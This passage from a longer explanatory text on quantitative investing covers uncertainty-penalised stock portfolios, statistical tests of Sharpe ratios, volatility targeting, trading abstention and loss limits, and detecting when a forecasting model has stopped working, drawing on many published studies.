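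They tested four ways of weighting the same forecasts on US stock data from 1962 to 2016. Each portfolio was long the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts and short the tenth with the lowest.

| Weights within each group | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| By company size | 0.91 |
| Equal | 2.44 |
| By forecast | 2.98 |
| By forecast, with a penalty for uncertainty | 3.44 |

The penalty raised the Sharpe ratio from 2.98 to 3.44 and considerably reduced volatility. Unlike ranges built from past errors, the penalty uses the uncertainty of the expected return itself, so these gains are more direct evidence that estimation uncertainty matters. However, the most uncertain stocks were also extremely illiquid (hard to trade without moving the price), so the penalty may have worked partly by avoiding them.

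The choice of weights had a larger effect than the penalty. Weighting by company size gave a Sharpe ratio of 0.91, compared with 2.44 for equal weights. Much of the performance therefore came from smaller companies.

### The margin of error of a Sharpe ratio

The standard error of an average annual return is σ/√*T*. Dividing it by the volatility, σ, gives the approximate standard error of a Sharpe ratio, 1/√*T*, which is 0.16 after 39 years.

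The exact formula adds a small amount because volatility is also an estimate. For a monthly Sharpe ratio *S* and *n* months of independent, bell-shaped returns, the standard error is

√((1 + *S*²/2)/*n*)

The ordinary portfolio of 500 firms has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.15, or 0.33 monthly. With *n* = 468, the standard error of the monthly ratio is 0.047, or 0.16 annualized. The 95% confidence interval for the annual ratio is about 0.83 to 1.47. The cautious portfolio has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.24, with an interval of about 0.92 to 1.56.

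The overlap of these intervals does not settle which portfolio is better, because the two portfolios often hold the same stocks and gain or lose in the same months. Much of the luck cancels out when one subtracts one Sharpe ratio from the other. If ρ is the correlation between the portfolios' returns, the standard error of the difference is

√([2 − 2ρ + ½(*S*₁² + *S*₂² − 2*S*₁*S*₂ρ²)]/*n*)

This is Jobson and Korkie's 1981 test with Memmel's 2003 correction. Liao and colleagues do not report the correlation, so the table includes several possible values. Before rounding, the difference between the two annual Sharpe ratios is 0.08.

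| Correlation | Standard error of the difference, per year | Difference divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.107 | 0.8 |
| 0.90 | 0.076 | 1.1 |
| 0.95 | 0.054 | 1.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.024 | 3.4 |

The difference is significant at the 5% level only if the correlation is above about 0.97. Such a high correlation seems unlikely for a portfolio that sets 71% of the positions to zero in a typical month. With a correlation of 0.9, confirming an improvement of this size would take about 126 years of data.

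The difference of 0.30 for the 1,000 largest firms is much harder to attribute to luck. It is 3.9 standard errors if the correlation is 0.9 and 2.8 if it is 0.8. Most of the improvements in the buy-only portfolios also exceed two standard errors at a correlation of 0.9. All these figures depend on returns following a bell curve, which is a poor assumption for portfolios with single months of 29% or more.

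### When the forecasts are estimates too

In *Sharpe Ratio Inference after Machine Learning*, Barendse and Cheng point out that the classical tests treat a portfolio's returns as given, although the portfolio depends on forecasts estimated from limited data. The tests therefore ignore the estimation error in those forecasts. This error matters if the aim is to measure the value of the information behind the forecasts, meaning the Sharpe ratio a trading rule would have with the true expected returns.

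Barendse and Cheng correct the average return and the variance for the effect of forecast errors, using a measure of how much each position changes with its forecast. In one of their theoretical examples, cutting the forecast error to a tenth reduces the bias of the ordinary Sharpe ratio to a tenth and that of the corrected ratio to a hundredth.

With real data, the ordinary and corrected Sharpe ratios were usually similar, but some confidence intervals became much wider after the correction, especially for very flexible models, and others became narrower. The largest gains from buying high-forecast stocks and shorting low-forecast ones remained significant.

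The correction does not directly show whether using forecast confidence improves a portfolio. If the true expected returns were known, there would be no estimation uncertainty and no reason to reduce positions because of it. A comparison of cautious and ordinary portfolios must therefore include the forecast errors. For this comparison, the classical tests do not account for how the result might change if the researcher had trained the network on a different sample.

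Allena developed a bootstrap test that accounts for forecast uncertainty. Under this test, even large differences in Sharpe ratio between the usual neural-network portfolios and simpler linear ones were not significant, but the confident portfolios did significantly better than all the alternatives.

### The best of many portfolios

The 1.24 is also one of several results. Liao and colleagues report portfolios at three confidence levels for each of three groups of firms, and six of these nine had a higher Sharpe ratio than the ordinary portfolio. They repeat the analysis with each type of standard error separately.

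If forecast confidence had no effect and each difference in Sharpe ratio had a standard error of 0.076, the best of nine independent comparisons would still show an average improvement of 0.11, more than the 0.08 for the 500 largest firms. The best of 100 would average 0.19. The nine portfolios overlap, so the effect of selection is smaller here, and Liao and colleagues report all nine rather than only the best.

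A simple correction for nine comparisons requires a difference of about 2.8 standard errors instead of 2. The improvement for 1,000 firms at the 50% level meets this threshold if the correlation with the ordinary portfolio is at least 0.8. A researcher could avoid the problem by using early data to choose the confidence level and later data to test only that level.

Liao and colleagues caution that they selected company characteristics researchers already knew were good predictors, and that the test period includes years when these worked particularly well. This inflates the Sharpe ratios of both portfolios, so they advise readers to focus on the difference between them. But that difference could also shrink if the forecasts become less informative.

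### Trading costs and recent data

Liao and colleagues do not deduct trading costs. For the 500 largest firms, the cautious portfolio's advantage was 0.7 percentage points a year at equal volatility. At a cost of 0.1 cents per dollar traded, extra trading worth seven times the investor's capital each year would cancel that advantage.

Whether the cautious portfolio trades more or less than the ordinary one depends on how stable the standard errors are. At the boundary of the non-participation zone, the position starts from zero and grows gradually, so a small change in the forecast causes only a small trade. The significance test for the buy-only portfolios instead gives a full position to a stock that barely passes, and the program sells all of it if the stock barely fails a month later.

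Avoiding stocks with uncertain forecasts could also lower trading costs. If the most uncertain stocks are the hardest to trade, as Filipović and Pasricha found, a portfolio that avoids them spends less on each trade, and comparisons that leave out trading costs understate its advantage. Portfolios with short positions also pay fees to borrow shares. Liao and colleagues cite research in which many known patterns in stock returns were no longer profitable after these fees.

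The very high returns in some of these tests would be hard to earn in practice. When Liao and colleagues chose 100 stocks from all firms, the portfolios with and without the significance test both earned about 67% a year, and each doubled in value in a single month. When they left out the smallest quarter of firms, the returns fell to between 27% and 29% a year.

Machine-learning portfolios in general have done less well in recent data. *Reassessing Use of Machine Learning in Stock Portfolio Construction*, LeCompte's summary for CXO Advisory of a 2026 paper by Janisch, Dreyer and colleagues, reports that the gains came mainly from small, illiquid stocks and weakened in recent samples, especially after 2020. That retest extended the data to 2023. The test by Liao and colleagues ended in 2021 and the data of Filipović and Pasricha ended in 2016, so both include little or no data from the period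 when the underlying forecasts became less profitable.

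## Cutting exposure when volatility rises

The portfolios in the previous section needed a standard error for every forecast. The commonest safeguard in practice, volatility targeting, needs only a forecast of volatility:

position = target volatility / forecast volatility

Suppose an investor with $100,000 targets volatility of 15% a year. When forecast volatility is 15%, the investor holds $100,000 of stock and typically gains or loses about $945 a day. If forecast volatility jumps to 45%, the position falls to one third, so the investor sells $66,667 of stock. The typical daily gain or loss is still about $945, compared with $2,835 without the sale.

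The effect on growth depends on what happens to the expected return. Under the growth formula *f*μ − *f*²σ²/2, a position of 1 grows at μ − 10.1% a year when volatility is 45%, and a position of one third grows at μ/3 − 1.1%. The two rates are equal when μ is 13.5%. If the expected excess return was 6% in the calm market, it would have to more than double for the full position to grow faster.

The Kelly fraction μ/σ² shows how large the cut should be. When volatility triples and μ stays the same, the position should fall to one ninth of its original size. If μ also triples, the position should fall to one third, as it does under volatility targeting. If μ rises ninefold, the position should stay the same.

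### What volatility predicts

The rule relies on volatility persisting, the pattern GARCH models describe, and on expected returns not rising enough to make up for the extra risk.

In *Changing Risk-Return Profiles*, a 2018 study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crump, Everaert and colleagues tested both ideas on about a century of US data. They related each quarter's stock market return to the previous quarter's realised volatility, which is calculated from daily returns. Their main measure used financial companies' shares. Higher volatility hardly changed the average or median return in the next quarter, but it sharply lowered the 5% quantile and raised the 95% quantile. Over a full year, the distribution of returns widened mostly on the losing side.

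Crump and colleagues then built a predictive distribution for each quarter from 1947 to 2021, using only earlier returns. They scored each distribution by the probability density it assigned to the return that followed. Distributions that used recent volatility consistently scored better than one that used only the long-run history. *Changing Risk-Return Profiles* (2018), a summary on the bank's Liberty Street Economics blog, shows, for example, that the forecast for late 1993 was much narrower than the long-run distribution and the one for late 2008 was much wider.

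Volatility forecasts can also help divide money between assets. Curran, O'Sullivan and Zalla (2020), in *Can Volatility Solve the Naive Portfolio Puzzle?*, applied 14 volatility models to six datasets. On average, their portfolios had a 30% higher Sharpe ratio and 9% lower volatility than equally weighted portfolios. The one type of portfolio that also used estimated returns did worse than the others, which Curran and colleagues attribute to errors in those estimates.

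### Do volatility-managed portfolios earn more for their risk?

*Volatility-Managed Portfolios* (Moreira and Muir, 2017) makes the strongest case for cutting exposure. Moreira and Muir divided position sizes by variance instead of volatility, so a position falls to one ninth of its size when volatility triples. They applied the rule to the US stock market and to several factors, which are portfolios that buy one kind of stock and short another. Most of the managed versions had a positive alpha relative to the original portfolio rather than the market.

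Cederburg, O'Doherty and colleagues (2020), in *On the performance of volatility-managed portfolios*, confirmed those alphas but questioned whether an investor could have earned them. They first compared each managed portfolio directly with the original, scaling both to the same volatility. Four of the results, with data to 2016, show how much the effect varies:

| Portfolio | Original Sharpe ratio | Managed Sharpe ratio |
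|---|---|---|
| Whole market | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Small companies minus large | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Cheap stocks minus expensive | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Momentum | 0.48 | 0.99 |

Even with 90 years of data, the improvement for the whole market was not statistically significant. Across 103 factors and other stock strategies, the managed version had a higher Sharpe ratio in 53 cases and a lower one in 50. Eight of the improvements were significant, five of them for momentum strategies.

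Yet 77 of the 103 managed portfolios had a positive alpha. The third row of the table shows how both results can hold. The managed portfolio of cheap stocks earned 4.64% a year, less than the original's 4.84%. But the correlation between the two was only 0.57, so exposure to the original accounts for 0.57 × 4.84% = 2.76%, and the remaining 1.88% is alpha. Some mixture of the two portfolios would therefore have beaten the original, but an investor could have calculated the best mixture only afterward.

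Cederburg and colleagues therefore estimated the mixture from past data at each date. In 72 of the 103 cases, the original portfolio alone would have given the investor a higher certainty-equivalent return. For the whole market, the mixture had a Sharpe ratio of 0.42, against 0.46 for the original. They blame the changing relation between the managed and original portfolios.

They also simulated returns with volatility that was persistent but unrelated to later returns. In these simulations, the managed version won in about 66 of 103 cases on average, significantly more than the actual 53. So for many of these strategies, returns tended to be higher after volatile months, which offset part of the benefit of cutting exposure. For the whole market, this effect took only 0.24 percentage points off an alpha of 4.63% a year, and the persistence of volatility accounted for the rest.

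### Trading costs and downside volatility

Trading costs weaken the case further for most factors. In *Do limits to arbitrage explain the benefits of volatility-managed portfolios?*, Barroso and Detzel (2021) found that, after costs, managed factors generally had no alpha and significantly lower Sharpe ratios, even with six methods of trading more cheaply. The exception was the managed market portfolio, which kept its alpha.

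DeMiguel, Martín-Utrera and Uppal (2024), in *A Multifactor Perspective on Volatility-Managed Portfolios*, replied by managing nine factors together. If one factor requires selling $100 of a stock and another requires buying $80 of it, the combined portfolio sells only $20. After costs, four of the nine factors lost money when managed separately, but all nine made money with this netting. They also accounted for costs when choosing trades, and cut some factors more than others when market volatility rose. Between 1977 and 2020, the combined portfolio's out-of-sample Sharpe ratio after costs was 13% higher than that of a similar portfolio that did not adjust for volatility, a difference significant at the 1% level.

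Another reply changes the measure of volatility. Wang and Yan (2021), in *Downside risk and the performance of volatility-managed portfolios*, calculated it from negative returns only. They repeated the test of mixtures estimated from past data, with 103 strategies and data to 2018:

| Mixture of managed and original portfolios | Wins with total volatility | Wins with downside volatility |
|---|---|---|
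| Estimated from past data | 50 of 103 | 70 of 103 |
| Fixed in advance, such as half and half | 64 to 68 | 80 to 81 |

Fixed mixtures do better because the investor has nothing to estimate, which is also the advantage of equal weights. The gain from using downside volatility comes instead from predicting direction to some extent, since high downside volatility tended to precede low returns. Wang and Yan tested this version of the rule on largely the same history in which the total-volatility version had already given disappointing results, so newer data would be a stronger test.

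### Volatility control without borrowing

All these managed portfolios sometimes need large loans. A more cautious version only moves money into cash and never borrows. Devanathan, Tzikas and Boyd (2026), in *Simple Dynamic Stock/Bond/Gold Portfolios*, applied it to a mix of 60% US stocks and 40% bonds from 2006 to the end of 2025. Each month they estimated volatility from the previous 11 trading days and, if it was above 7%, reduced the holding in proportion. The results include trading costs:

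| | 60/40 portfolio | With volatility control |
|---|---|---|
| Annual return | 8.1% | 7.1% |
| Volatility | 11.3% | 7.4% |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Maximum drawdown | 33.7% | 16.9% |
| Annual turnover | 3% | 85% |

Part of the lower drawdown again comes from holding less of the portfolio. An investor who always kept about 65% in the ordinary portfolio and the rest in cash would have had the same volatility and a drawdown of roughly 24%. The timing of the cuts accounts for the remaining 7 percentage points of the reduction, and for about 1.1 points of extra return a year at equal volatility.

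Volatility control raised the Sharpe ratio from 0.13 to 0.35 in the five years that included the 2008 crisis, but left it at 0.99 in the next five. Devanathan and colleagues also chose the 11-day window after trying several others, which biases the results slightly in the rule's favour. Taxes reduce the benefit too, because frequent selling makes gains taxable sooner. In a version of the portfolio with 20% gold, volatility control raised the Sharpe ratio from 0.70 to 0.82 before tax, but only from 0.52 to 0.53 for an investor in the top US tax bracket.

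Cutting exposure when volatility rises seems to reduce drawdown more dependably than it improves the Sharpe ratio. In a test on 115 stocks, *Memory, Roughness, and Information Persistence in Financial Markets* (2026) reports a Sharpe ratio of 0.73 without volatility management and 0.71 to 0.73 with it. The maximum drawdown fell from 28% to between 18% and 20%. Holding smaller positions throughout would have reduced it only to about 25%.

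### When the loss comes before the signal

A program that measures volatility from past returns can react to a sudden fall only after losing money. Suppose volatility has been 15%, the investor's position is 1, and the market drops 8% in a day, so the investor loses the full 8%. The 11-day estimate then jumps to about 41%, and the program cuts the position to 0.37. If the market now recovers completely, the investor regains only about 3% and is still down 5%. After 11 trading days, the fall drops out of the window and the program buys back.

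A longer window would not have prevented the loss, and it would slow the response to a lasting rise in volatility. A short window makes the estimate noisy. With 11 daily returns, the standard error is about 21% of the true volatility, so a constant volatility of 15% often looks like 12% or 18%, and the program trades even though volatility has not changed.

Borrowing makes a sudden fall much more dangerous, because the rule sets the largest positions when markets have been calm. If volatility had been 7.5%, the position would have been 2 and the same fall would have cost 16%. In the tests by Cederburg and colleagues, the managed market portfolio needed a position of 6.47 or more in one month out of 100. At that size, a fall of 15.5% wipes out the investor's capital. Full-sample results can hide this danger, because researchers often choose the overall scale of the positions with hindsight.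 After correcting for look-ahead bias, *Volatility-managed portfolio* (2019) found maximum drawdowns between 68% and 93% in almost all cases, and the strategy beat the market only during the financial crisis.

As in the single-stock example, the rule also offers no protection when a forecast fails in a calm market.

### When many funds follow the same rule

If many funds target volatility, a rise in volatility makes them all sell. Their sales can push prices down, which raises measured volatility and leads to more sales.

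The rule requires the most selling when volatility rises just after a calm period. Suppose funds with $400 billion of capital all target 10% volatility. If volatility rises by one percentage point from 11.4%, they must sell about $28 billion of their holdings. If it rises by the same amount from 30%, they must sell only about $4 billion.

Volatility-control funds were vulnerable to a rise in volatility at the start of October 2026. HedgeCo's *Volatility-Control Funds Neared Record Equity Exposure, Raising Selloff Risk* (2026) cites Deutsche Bank data showing the share of their money in stocks at the 98th percentile of its range since 2010. Barclays estimated that a typical fund with a 10% volatility target held about 88% in stocks. Further calm might lead such funds to buy another $25 billion of stocks, but a mildly bad market could cut the share below 40% and lead them to sell more than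 $100 billion. Under the rule, a cut from 88% to below 40% corresponds to a rise in volatility from about 11% to above 25%.

Hedgeweek, citing Bloomberg, reported that these funds had sold about $400 billion of shares between mid-October and 25 November. The Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, was moving 3% to 6% a day. A daily volatility of 3% is equivalent to 48% a year. At that level, a fund targeting 10% annual volatility would keep only about a fifth of its money in the index.

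The sales figure is hard to reconcile with the earlier estimates. Banks had put the funds' total assets at $300 billion to $500 billion, so sales of $400 billion would be most of what they owned, or more than all of it. The two figures may cover different groups of funds, or the later one may count shares that funds sold, bought back and sold again. Neither report measures how far the sales moved prices, and investors also had other reasons to sell AI stocks.

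Trend-following funds, which buy rising markets and short falling ones, also sold. Goldman Sachs expected them to sell another $68 billion over the next five trading days, even though shares had recently recovered. But lower holdings leave both kinds of fund room to buy again once markets settle.

The historical tests of volatility management include a small trading cost but otherwise assume that neither the investor's trades nor those of others using the same rule move prices. That assumption is more reasonable for one household with a 60/40 portfolio than for an industry with hundreds of billions of dollars.

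### What a more elaborate measure must beat

A portfolio that uses estimation uncertainty should have to outperform the same portfolio with volatility targeting instead, at equal average volatility and after trading costs. Beating the unmanaged portfolio is too easy a test, because a portfolio that sets its exposure using only an 11-day standard deviation can sometimes do that too.

More complicated risk measures do not necessarily pass this test. Devanathan and colleagues tried seven standard methods of sizing positions by risk and got Sharpe ratios between 0.60 and 0.85. Volatility control on the portfolio with gold had already reached 0.82. Adding a return forecast and a limit on estimated risk raised the ratio to 1.08, so in their experiment a forecast of direction helped more than a refined measure of risk.

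*Managing Portfolios Across the Return Distribution* (Baruník, Sárkány and Janásek, 2025) tests a program that divides money among 11 factors to improve the 10% quantile of returns, cutting the factors with the worst recent losses first. The paper rightly compares this program with a portfolio managed by market volatility. The program's out-of-sample Sharpe ratio was 0.27 higher.

The results for calm and volatile markets are less clear-cut:

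| Sharpe ratio | Calmest fifth of days | Most volatile fifth of days |
|---|---|---|
| Unmanaged | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Managed by market volatility | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| Managed by the 10% quantile | 0.47 | 0.57 |

In volatile markets, the new method clearly beat the volatility-managed portfolio, but its alpha over that portfolio was not statistically significant. The volatility-managed portfolio was also a weak benchmark on those days, with an average loss of 3.0% in the worst 5% of cases, compared with 2.1% for the unmanaged portfolio. The unmanaged portfolio had a slightly higher Sharpe ratio than the new method, but the new method lost less on the worst days.

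## Deciding not to trade

Volatility targeting makes every position smaller when markets are turbulent. With abstention, the program can instead skip only the trades whose forecasts seem too unreliable. The non-participation zone described earlier does this within a portfolio. Skipping trades can give up profits as well as avoid losses.

### The reject option

The idea of declining to answer comes from pattern recognition. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for a system that may leave an input unclassified. Suppose the penalty is 1 for an error, *c* for a rejection, and 0 for a correct answer. If the most likely class has probability *p*, the average penalty for answering is 1 − *p*, so the system should reject the input when 1 − *p* is greater than *c*. With *c* = 0.2, it answers only when *p* is above 80%. *Classification with Rejection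 Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system does not need the exact probability, because it would answer at either 88% or 96%.

Researchers now call this approach selective prediction. In the version that *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies to identifying molecules, each prediction gets a confidence score, and the model commits to a prediction only if the score reaches a threshold. A higher threshold accepts fewer cases and, if the score is informative, leaves fewer errors among them. The risk–coverage curve plots the error among accepted cases against the share accepted. (Coverage here has nothing to do with the coverage of a prediction interval.)

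In trading, the lowest error does not necessarily bring the highest profit. The table shows a made-up set of 1,000 forecasts. Each trade is worth $10,000, the price moves 1.5% up or down, and trading costs 0.1%.

| Forecasts accepted | Wrong direction | Profit per trade | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 48% | −$4 | −$4,000 |
| 300 | 44% | $8 | $2,400 |
| 50 | 38% | $26 | $1,300 |

The middle threshold earns the most, even though the strictest one has the fewest errors. If the program had the exact probability of each move, it should accept every forecast with more than a 53.3% chance of being right, because above that level the average gain exceeds the cost.

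*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, as a trading program's probabilities always do.

### A lower bound for each trade

A common precaution is to trade only if the lower confidence bound of the forecast exceeds the cost:

*m̂* − *zs* > *c*

Here *m̂* is the forecast return, *s* is its standard error, *c* is now the trading cost, and *z* sets the confidence level. For a one-sided 90% bound, *z* is 1.28.

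Suppose the forecast is 30 basis points, the cost is 10 and the standard error is 25. The lower bound is 30 − 1.28 × 25, or about −2, which is below the cost, so the program does not trade, even though the expected gain after costs is 20 basis points. It would trade only if the forecast were above 42 basis points or the standard error were below about 16.

The expected gain is 20 only if the forecast has already been shrunk to its posterior mean, with 25 as the posterior standard deviation. Suppose instead that 30 is a raw estimate with a standard error of 25, and that the true expected returns of such trades scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 10. The program should then shrink the estimate to 14% of its value, or 4 basis points. This is less than the cost, so the program should skip the trade even without a lower bound. Using the bound can partly make up for failing to shrink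 a forecast, but if the forecast is already shrunk, the bound adds extra caution.

Like the significance test for buy-only portfolios, a fixed threshold can increase trading costs, because a small change in the forecast can trigger a full-sized trade. *The Logic of Factor Portfolios* (2026) gives formulas for this effect. If costs rise with the square of trade size and the signal has a correlation of 0.95 between one period and the next, splitting stocks at the median makes trading almost four times as expensive as weighting them by rank. If costs are proportional to trade size, the comparison depends on the data. A buffer zone reduces the problem by keeping a stock until its rank falls well below the level required to buy it.

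### When forecast errors are shared

Suppose the program finds 100 trades like the one above, each with a shrunken forecast of 30 and a standard error of 25. It rejects them all. At $10,000 per trade, it gives up an expected profit of $2,000.

If the errors are independent, they largely cancel out. The standard error of the average forecast is 25/√100 = 2.5, so the average is almost certainly above the cost, and abstaining is a mistake. If each pair of errors has a correlation ρ, the standard error of the average over *n* trades is

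*s*√(1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)ρ)

| Error correlation | Standard error of the average | 90% lower bound of the average | Chance that the average trade has a negative expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 26.8 | Almost zero |
| 0.3 | 13.9 | 12.2 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 17.8 | 7.2 | 13% |
| 1 | 25.0 | −2.0 | 21% |

With a correlation of 0.3, the standard error stays near 14 however many trades the program adds. Caution makes more sense here, because one mistake could cause losses across the whole group. The lower bound is still slightly above the cost of 10, so a rule that tested the group as a whole would allow the trades. It would block them once the correlation passed about 0.38.

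The program should therefore apply the bound to the whole group of trades. Not trading is most likely to be worthwhile when forecasts share errors, as stock forecasts largely do according to Liao and colleagues. A smaller position may still be better than none, since an investor with log utility should hold some position whenever the shrunken forecast exceeds the cost of trading. Sanderink reduces only the most uncertain positions and uses a separate control to switch off the whole strategy.

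### Do confidence scores find profitable trades?

Bai and Pukthuanthong (2025), in *Machine Learning Classification and Portfolio Allocation*, trained three types of model to predict whether a US stock would finish the next month in the top tenth by return, the bottom tenth or the middle. They averaged the models' probabilities and tested them between 1983 and 2021. Their measure of "machine uncertainty" is the entropy of the three probabilities *q*:

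−Σ *q* log₂ *q*

The entropy of the predicted probabilities is zero bits when the models are certain and 1.58 bits when all three outcomes are equally likely. Probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% give 0.57 bits, while 51%, 30% and 19% give 1.47.

Each additional bit of uncertainty lowered the share of correct predictions by 8.9 percentage points, so the score identifies less reliable forecasts. But skipping uncertain stocks could have reduced profits. An additional bit went with returns 18% a year lower among the previous month's worst performers and 6% a year higher among its best, so a trader who shorted past losers and bought past winners would have earned more from the uncertain stocks.

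Bai and Pukthuanthong tested a rule that trades a stock only when a second set of models, which forecasts returns, agrees with the classification. They did not test the related rule of skipping stocks with high entropy. Requiring agreement raised the Sharpe ratio from 1.67 to 1.85 when the portfolio held more money in larger companies, but barely changed it, from 3.35 to 3.36, when the portfolio held equal amounts in each stock. The larger improvement is about two standard errors if the portfolios with and without the rule have a correlation of 0.9, and fewer if the correlation is lower.

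Confidence scores can be quite informative for forecasts a few seconds ahead. *UQ-LOB* (Edward Manoharan, Baltakys and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the prices of seven cryptocurrencies 5, 10 and 15 seconds ahead. Its confidence score is the size of the predicted move divided by the move's predicted standard deviation. The paper measures accuracy with the F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and missed moves. At five seconds, the F1 score for rises and falls was 0.42 for all forecasts and 0.57 for the most confident 10%.

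Part of that increase is automatic, because confident forecasts are mostly made when the price is about to move. A stricter comparison used only large moves, where guessing scores about 0.5. For large falls, the F1 score rose from 0.69 in the more confident half of forecasts to 0.88 in the most confident 1%. But a trader cannot know in advance which moves will be large, and the test covered only two weeks in February 2026 and did not measure profits.

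*Short-horizon mean reversion in cryptocurrency markets* (Kitron and Wengrowicz, 2026) compares the gains from trading on forecasts with the cost of trading. Its model predicts the direction of the next 15-minute price move. Accepting only the most confident forecasts raised accuracy above 56% for both Bitcoin and Ether, while accuracy across all Bitcoin forecasts was about 52%. The average gain per trade rose to about 1.3 basis points, but the cheapest realistic way to buy and sell cost 5 basis points. If gains and losses were equal in size, 56% accuracy would cover that cost only if the average move were at least 42 basis points.

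None of the 183 cryptocurrency pairs earned enough to cover the 5-point cost at any threshold, so the right decision was to make no trades. A program could reach that decision only by comparing expected gains with costs, because trading on a high confidence score alone would have lost money.

### Traders that were allowed to abstain

*Safe Portfolio Learning from Untrusted Predictions* (MohammadpourAzari, Zarei and Fazli, 2026) comes closest to testing the lower-bound rule. Its program starts from a "safe" portfolio, which is fully invested in stocks but chosen without forecasts. It then decides whether to adjust that portfolio using a model's predictions of which stocks will do better than average.

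On 24 US stocks between February 2017 and September 2025, the program used the forecasts only if a conformal lower bound was positive. The bound was never positive in 2,166 daily decisions, so the program always held the safe portfolio. That portfolio returned 16.71% a year, compared with 16.58% for a version that always used the forecasts. Abstaining every day therefore did not reduce returns, but only because the forecasts did not help. An equal-weight portfolio returned 16.86%.

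On 82 other stocks, a less strict rule returned 14.17% a year, against 14.16% for always following the forecasts. It abstained on about 36% of decisions and traded a quarter less. Equal weights again did better, at 14.38%. MohammadpourAzari and colleagues examined this rule only after their planned test on the same stocks had failed, so they treat the result as exploratory.

They also simulated markets in which the forecasts were right for a third of the time, useless for a third and backwards for a third. Their full program could follow the forecasts, bet against them or abstain. When the simulation contained no signal, it abstained on 98% of decisions and lost almost nothing. With a real signal, it abstained on about a third and made money. But in periods when following the forecasts was right, it gave that choice only 26% to 30% of the weight, so it missed most of the available gain.

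Barton and colleagues tested whether a model could identify the cryptocurrency orders most likely to end in liquidation, when the exchange closes a leveraged position because its losses have nearly used up the trader's stake. Liquidations ended only 3.2% of positions but caused 74% of gross losses. Blocking the tenth of orders that the model ranked riskiest would have prevented 57 of the 205 liquidations when the model used 25 simple measurements, and 71 when it also used the output of a neural network that processed the order and market data. The second version would also have blocked about 570 other positions, so whether the filter pays depends on what those positions would have earned.

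A trader can also keep only part of the capital out of the market. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) added a rule to a language-model agent's prompt to hold 30% cash in uncertain or nervous markets. The agent held 30.3 percentage points less in stocks, and its maximum drawdown fell by 9.4 percentage points. In a market that fell 31%, holding that much less in stocks would by itself reduce the loss by about the same amount, so the result is not evidence that the agent timed its moves into cash well.

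*FinAbstain* (2026) proposes a forecaster that can abstain, and its charts show abstention improving accuracy and drawdown. The numbers are simulated values made up to test the charts and reporting, so they provide no evidence about trading.

### Loss limits and automatic shut-offs

A hard loss limit works without an estimate of how wrong a forecast may be. A stop-loss order sells a position once its price has fallen by a set amount, and a shut-off closes the whole strategy after a set loss. These controls respond to losses from any cause, including crowding and faulty software, but the system has to enforce them, and Knight Capital's $2 million limit did not stop its orders.

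Stop-loss orders act only after a loss has occurred, and the loss can exceed the limit. If a trader sets a stop-loss at 5% and the stock opens 12% lower after bad news overnight, the order sells at a loss of about 12%. Selling can also lock in a temporary loss, as it did in the August 2007 simulation for traders who closed their positions before Friday's rebound.

A shut-off is also a slow and unreliable way to detect that a strategy has failed. Suppose a strategy has an expected return of 10% a year and a volatility of 10%, and the program closes it if it loses 10% of its starting value. If returns follow a bell curve, a sound strategy has about a 9% chance of reaching that limit within a year. If the model has failed and the expected return is zero, the chance is only 32%, so the failed strategy will probably still be running a year later.

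Barton and colleagues found that automatically closing positions at preset levels would have improved the results of the trading agents they studied by an average of 39 basis points per position. Almost half of the positions that were at least 3% ahead at some point in their first 24 hours closed at a loss. Some of the improvement probably came from taking profits earlier. The benefit would be smaller with real money because every order in the simulated accounts filled at the current price.

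Before trading, a program can set a loss budget to limit its total losses. Suppose the budget is $1,000 and each position can lose at most $250. The program sets aside $250 for each open position and opens no more than four at a time, however good a fifth forecast looks. If a position closes at a loss, less remains for new ones. This works only when the program can reliably limit each loss, which is difficult for a short seller.

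MohammadpourAzari and colleagues compared such a budget with an evidence test that requires no budget. The test averages the results of up to 50 recently completed trades and allows a new one only if that average minus 1.645 standard errors is positive. The table shows results for the 82 stocks in basis points, relative to the safe portfolio. The amounts are small partly because the program could use only 20% of the capital.

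| Controls | Decisions with abstention | Average weight on forecast-based trades | Final result | Worst shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 63% | −26.8 | 26.8 |
| Evidence test | 62% | 12% | −16.5 | 16.5 |
| Loss budget | 0% | 25% | −10.6 | 10.6 |
| Both | 62% | 11% | −15.9 | 15.9 |

The loss budget alone had the smallest shortfall, although it allowed twice as much exposure as the evidence test. Per unit of average exposure, losses with the budget were the same as with no controls, as expected from trading less. With the evidence test, these losses were about three times as large, which suggests that the test let the program trade at the wrong times. Following the forecasts throughout would have finished 13.4 basis points ahead of the safe portfolio, with a worst shortfall of 18.2 basis points.

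These results come from one forecasting signal that had little value. With one of two other signals, the two controls came out in the opposite order.

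## Detecting that a model has stopped working

Loss limits are slow to stop a strategy whose forecasts have failed, so a better safeguard would detect the failure directly. How well it can do this depends on what has changed in the market.

### Changed inputs and changed meanings

A model might have only one input, whether analysts raised or cut their profit forecast for a company this week. If it has learned that a stock beats the market by 0.2% in the week after a raise and trails it by 0.2% after a cut, the program buys after raises and shorts after cuts.

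In a recession, analysts might raise only 10% of their forecasts instead of 50%. Statisticians call this covariate shift, a change in how often each input occurs. If raises and cuts have the same effect on prices as before, the model still works.

Suppose analysts still raise half of their forecasts, but so many traders buy ahead of a raise that the price overshoots and then falls. This is concept shift, a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome the model predicts.

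| | Usual market | Covariate shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of forecasts raised | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Relative return after a raise | 0.2% | 0.2% | −0.2% |
| Relative return after a cut | −0.2% | −0.2% | 0.2% |
| Average gain per position | 0.2% | 0.2% | −0.2% |

A monitor that compares this week's inputs with past inputs would raise a false alarm in the recession and miss the reversal, when the model actually fails. After the reversal, the program places the same orders with the same stated confidence as when it was making money.

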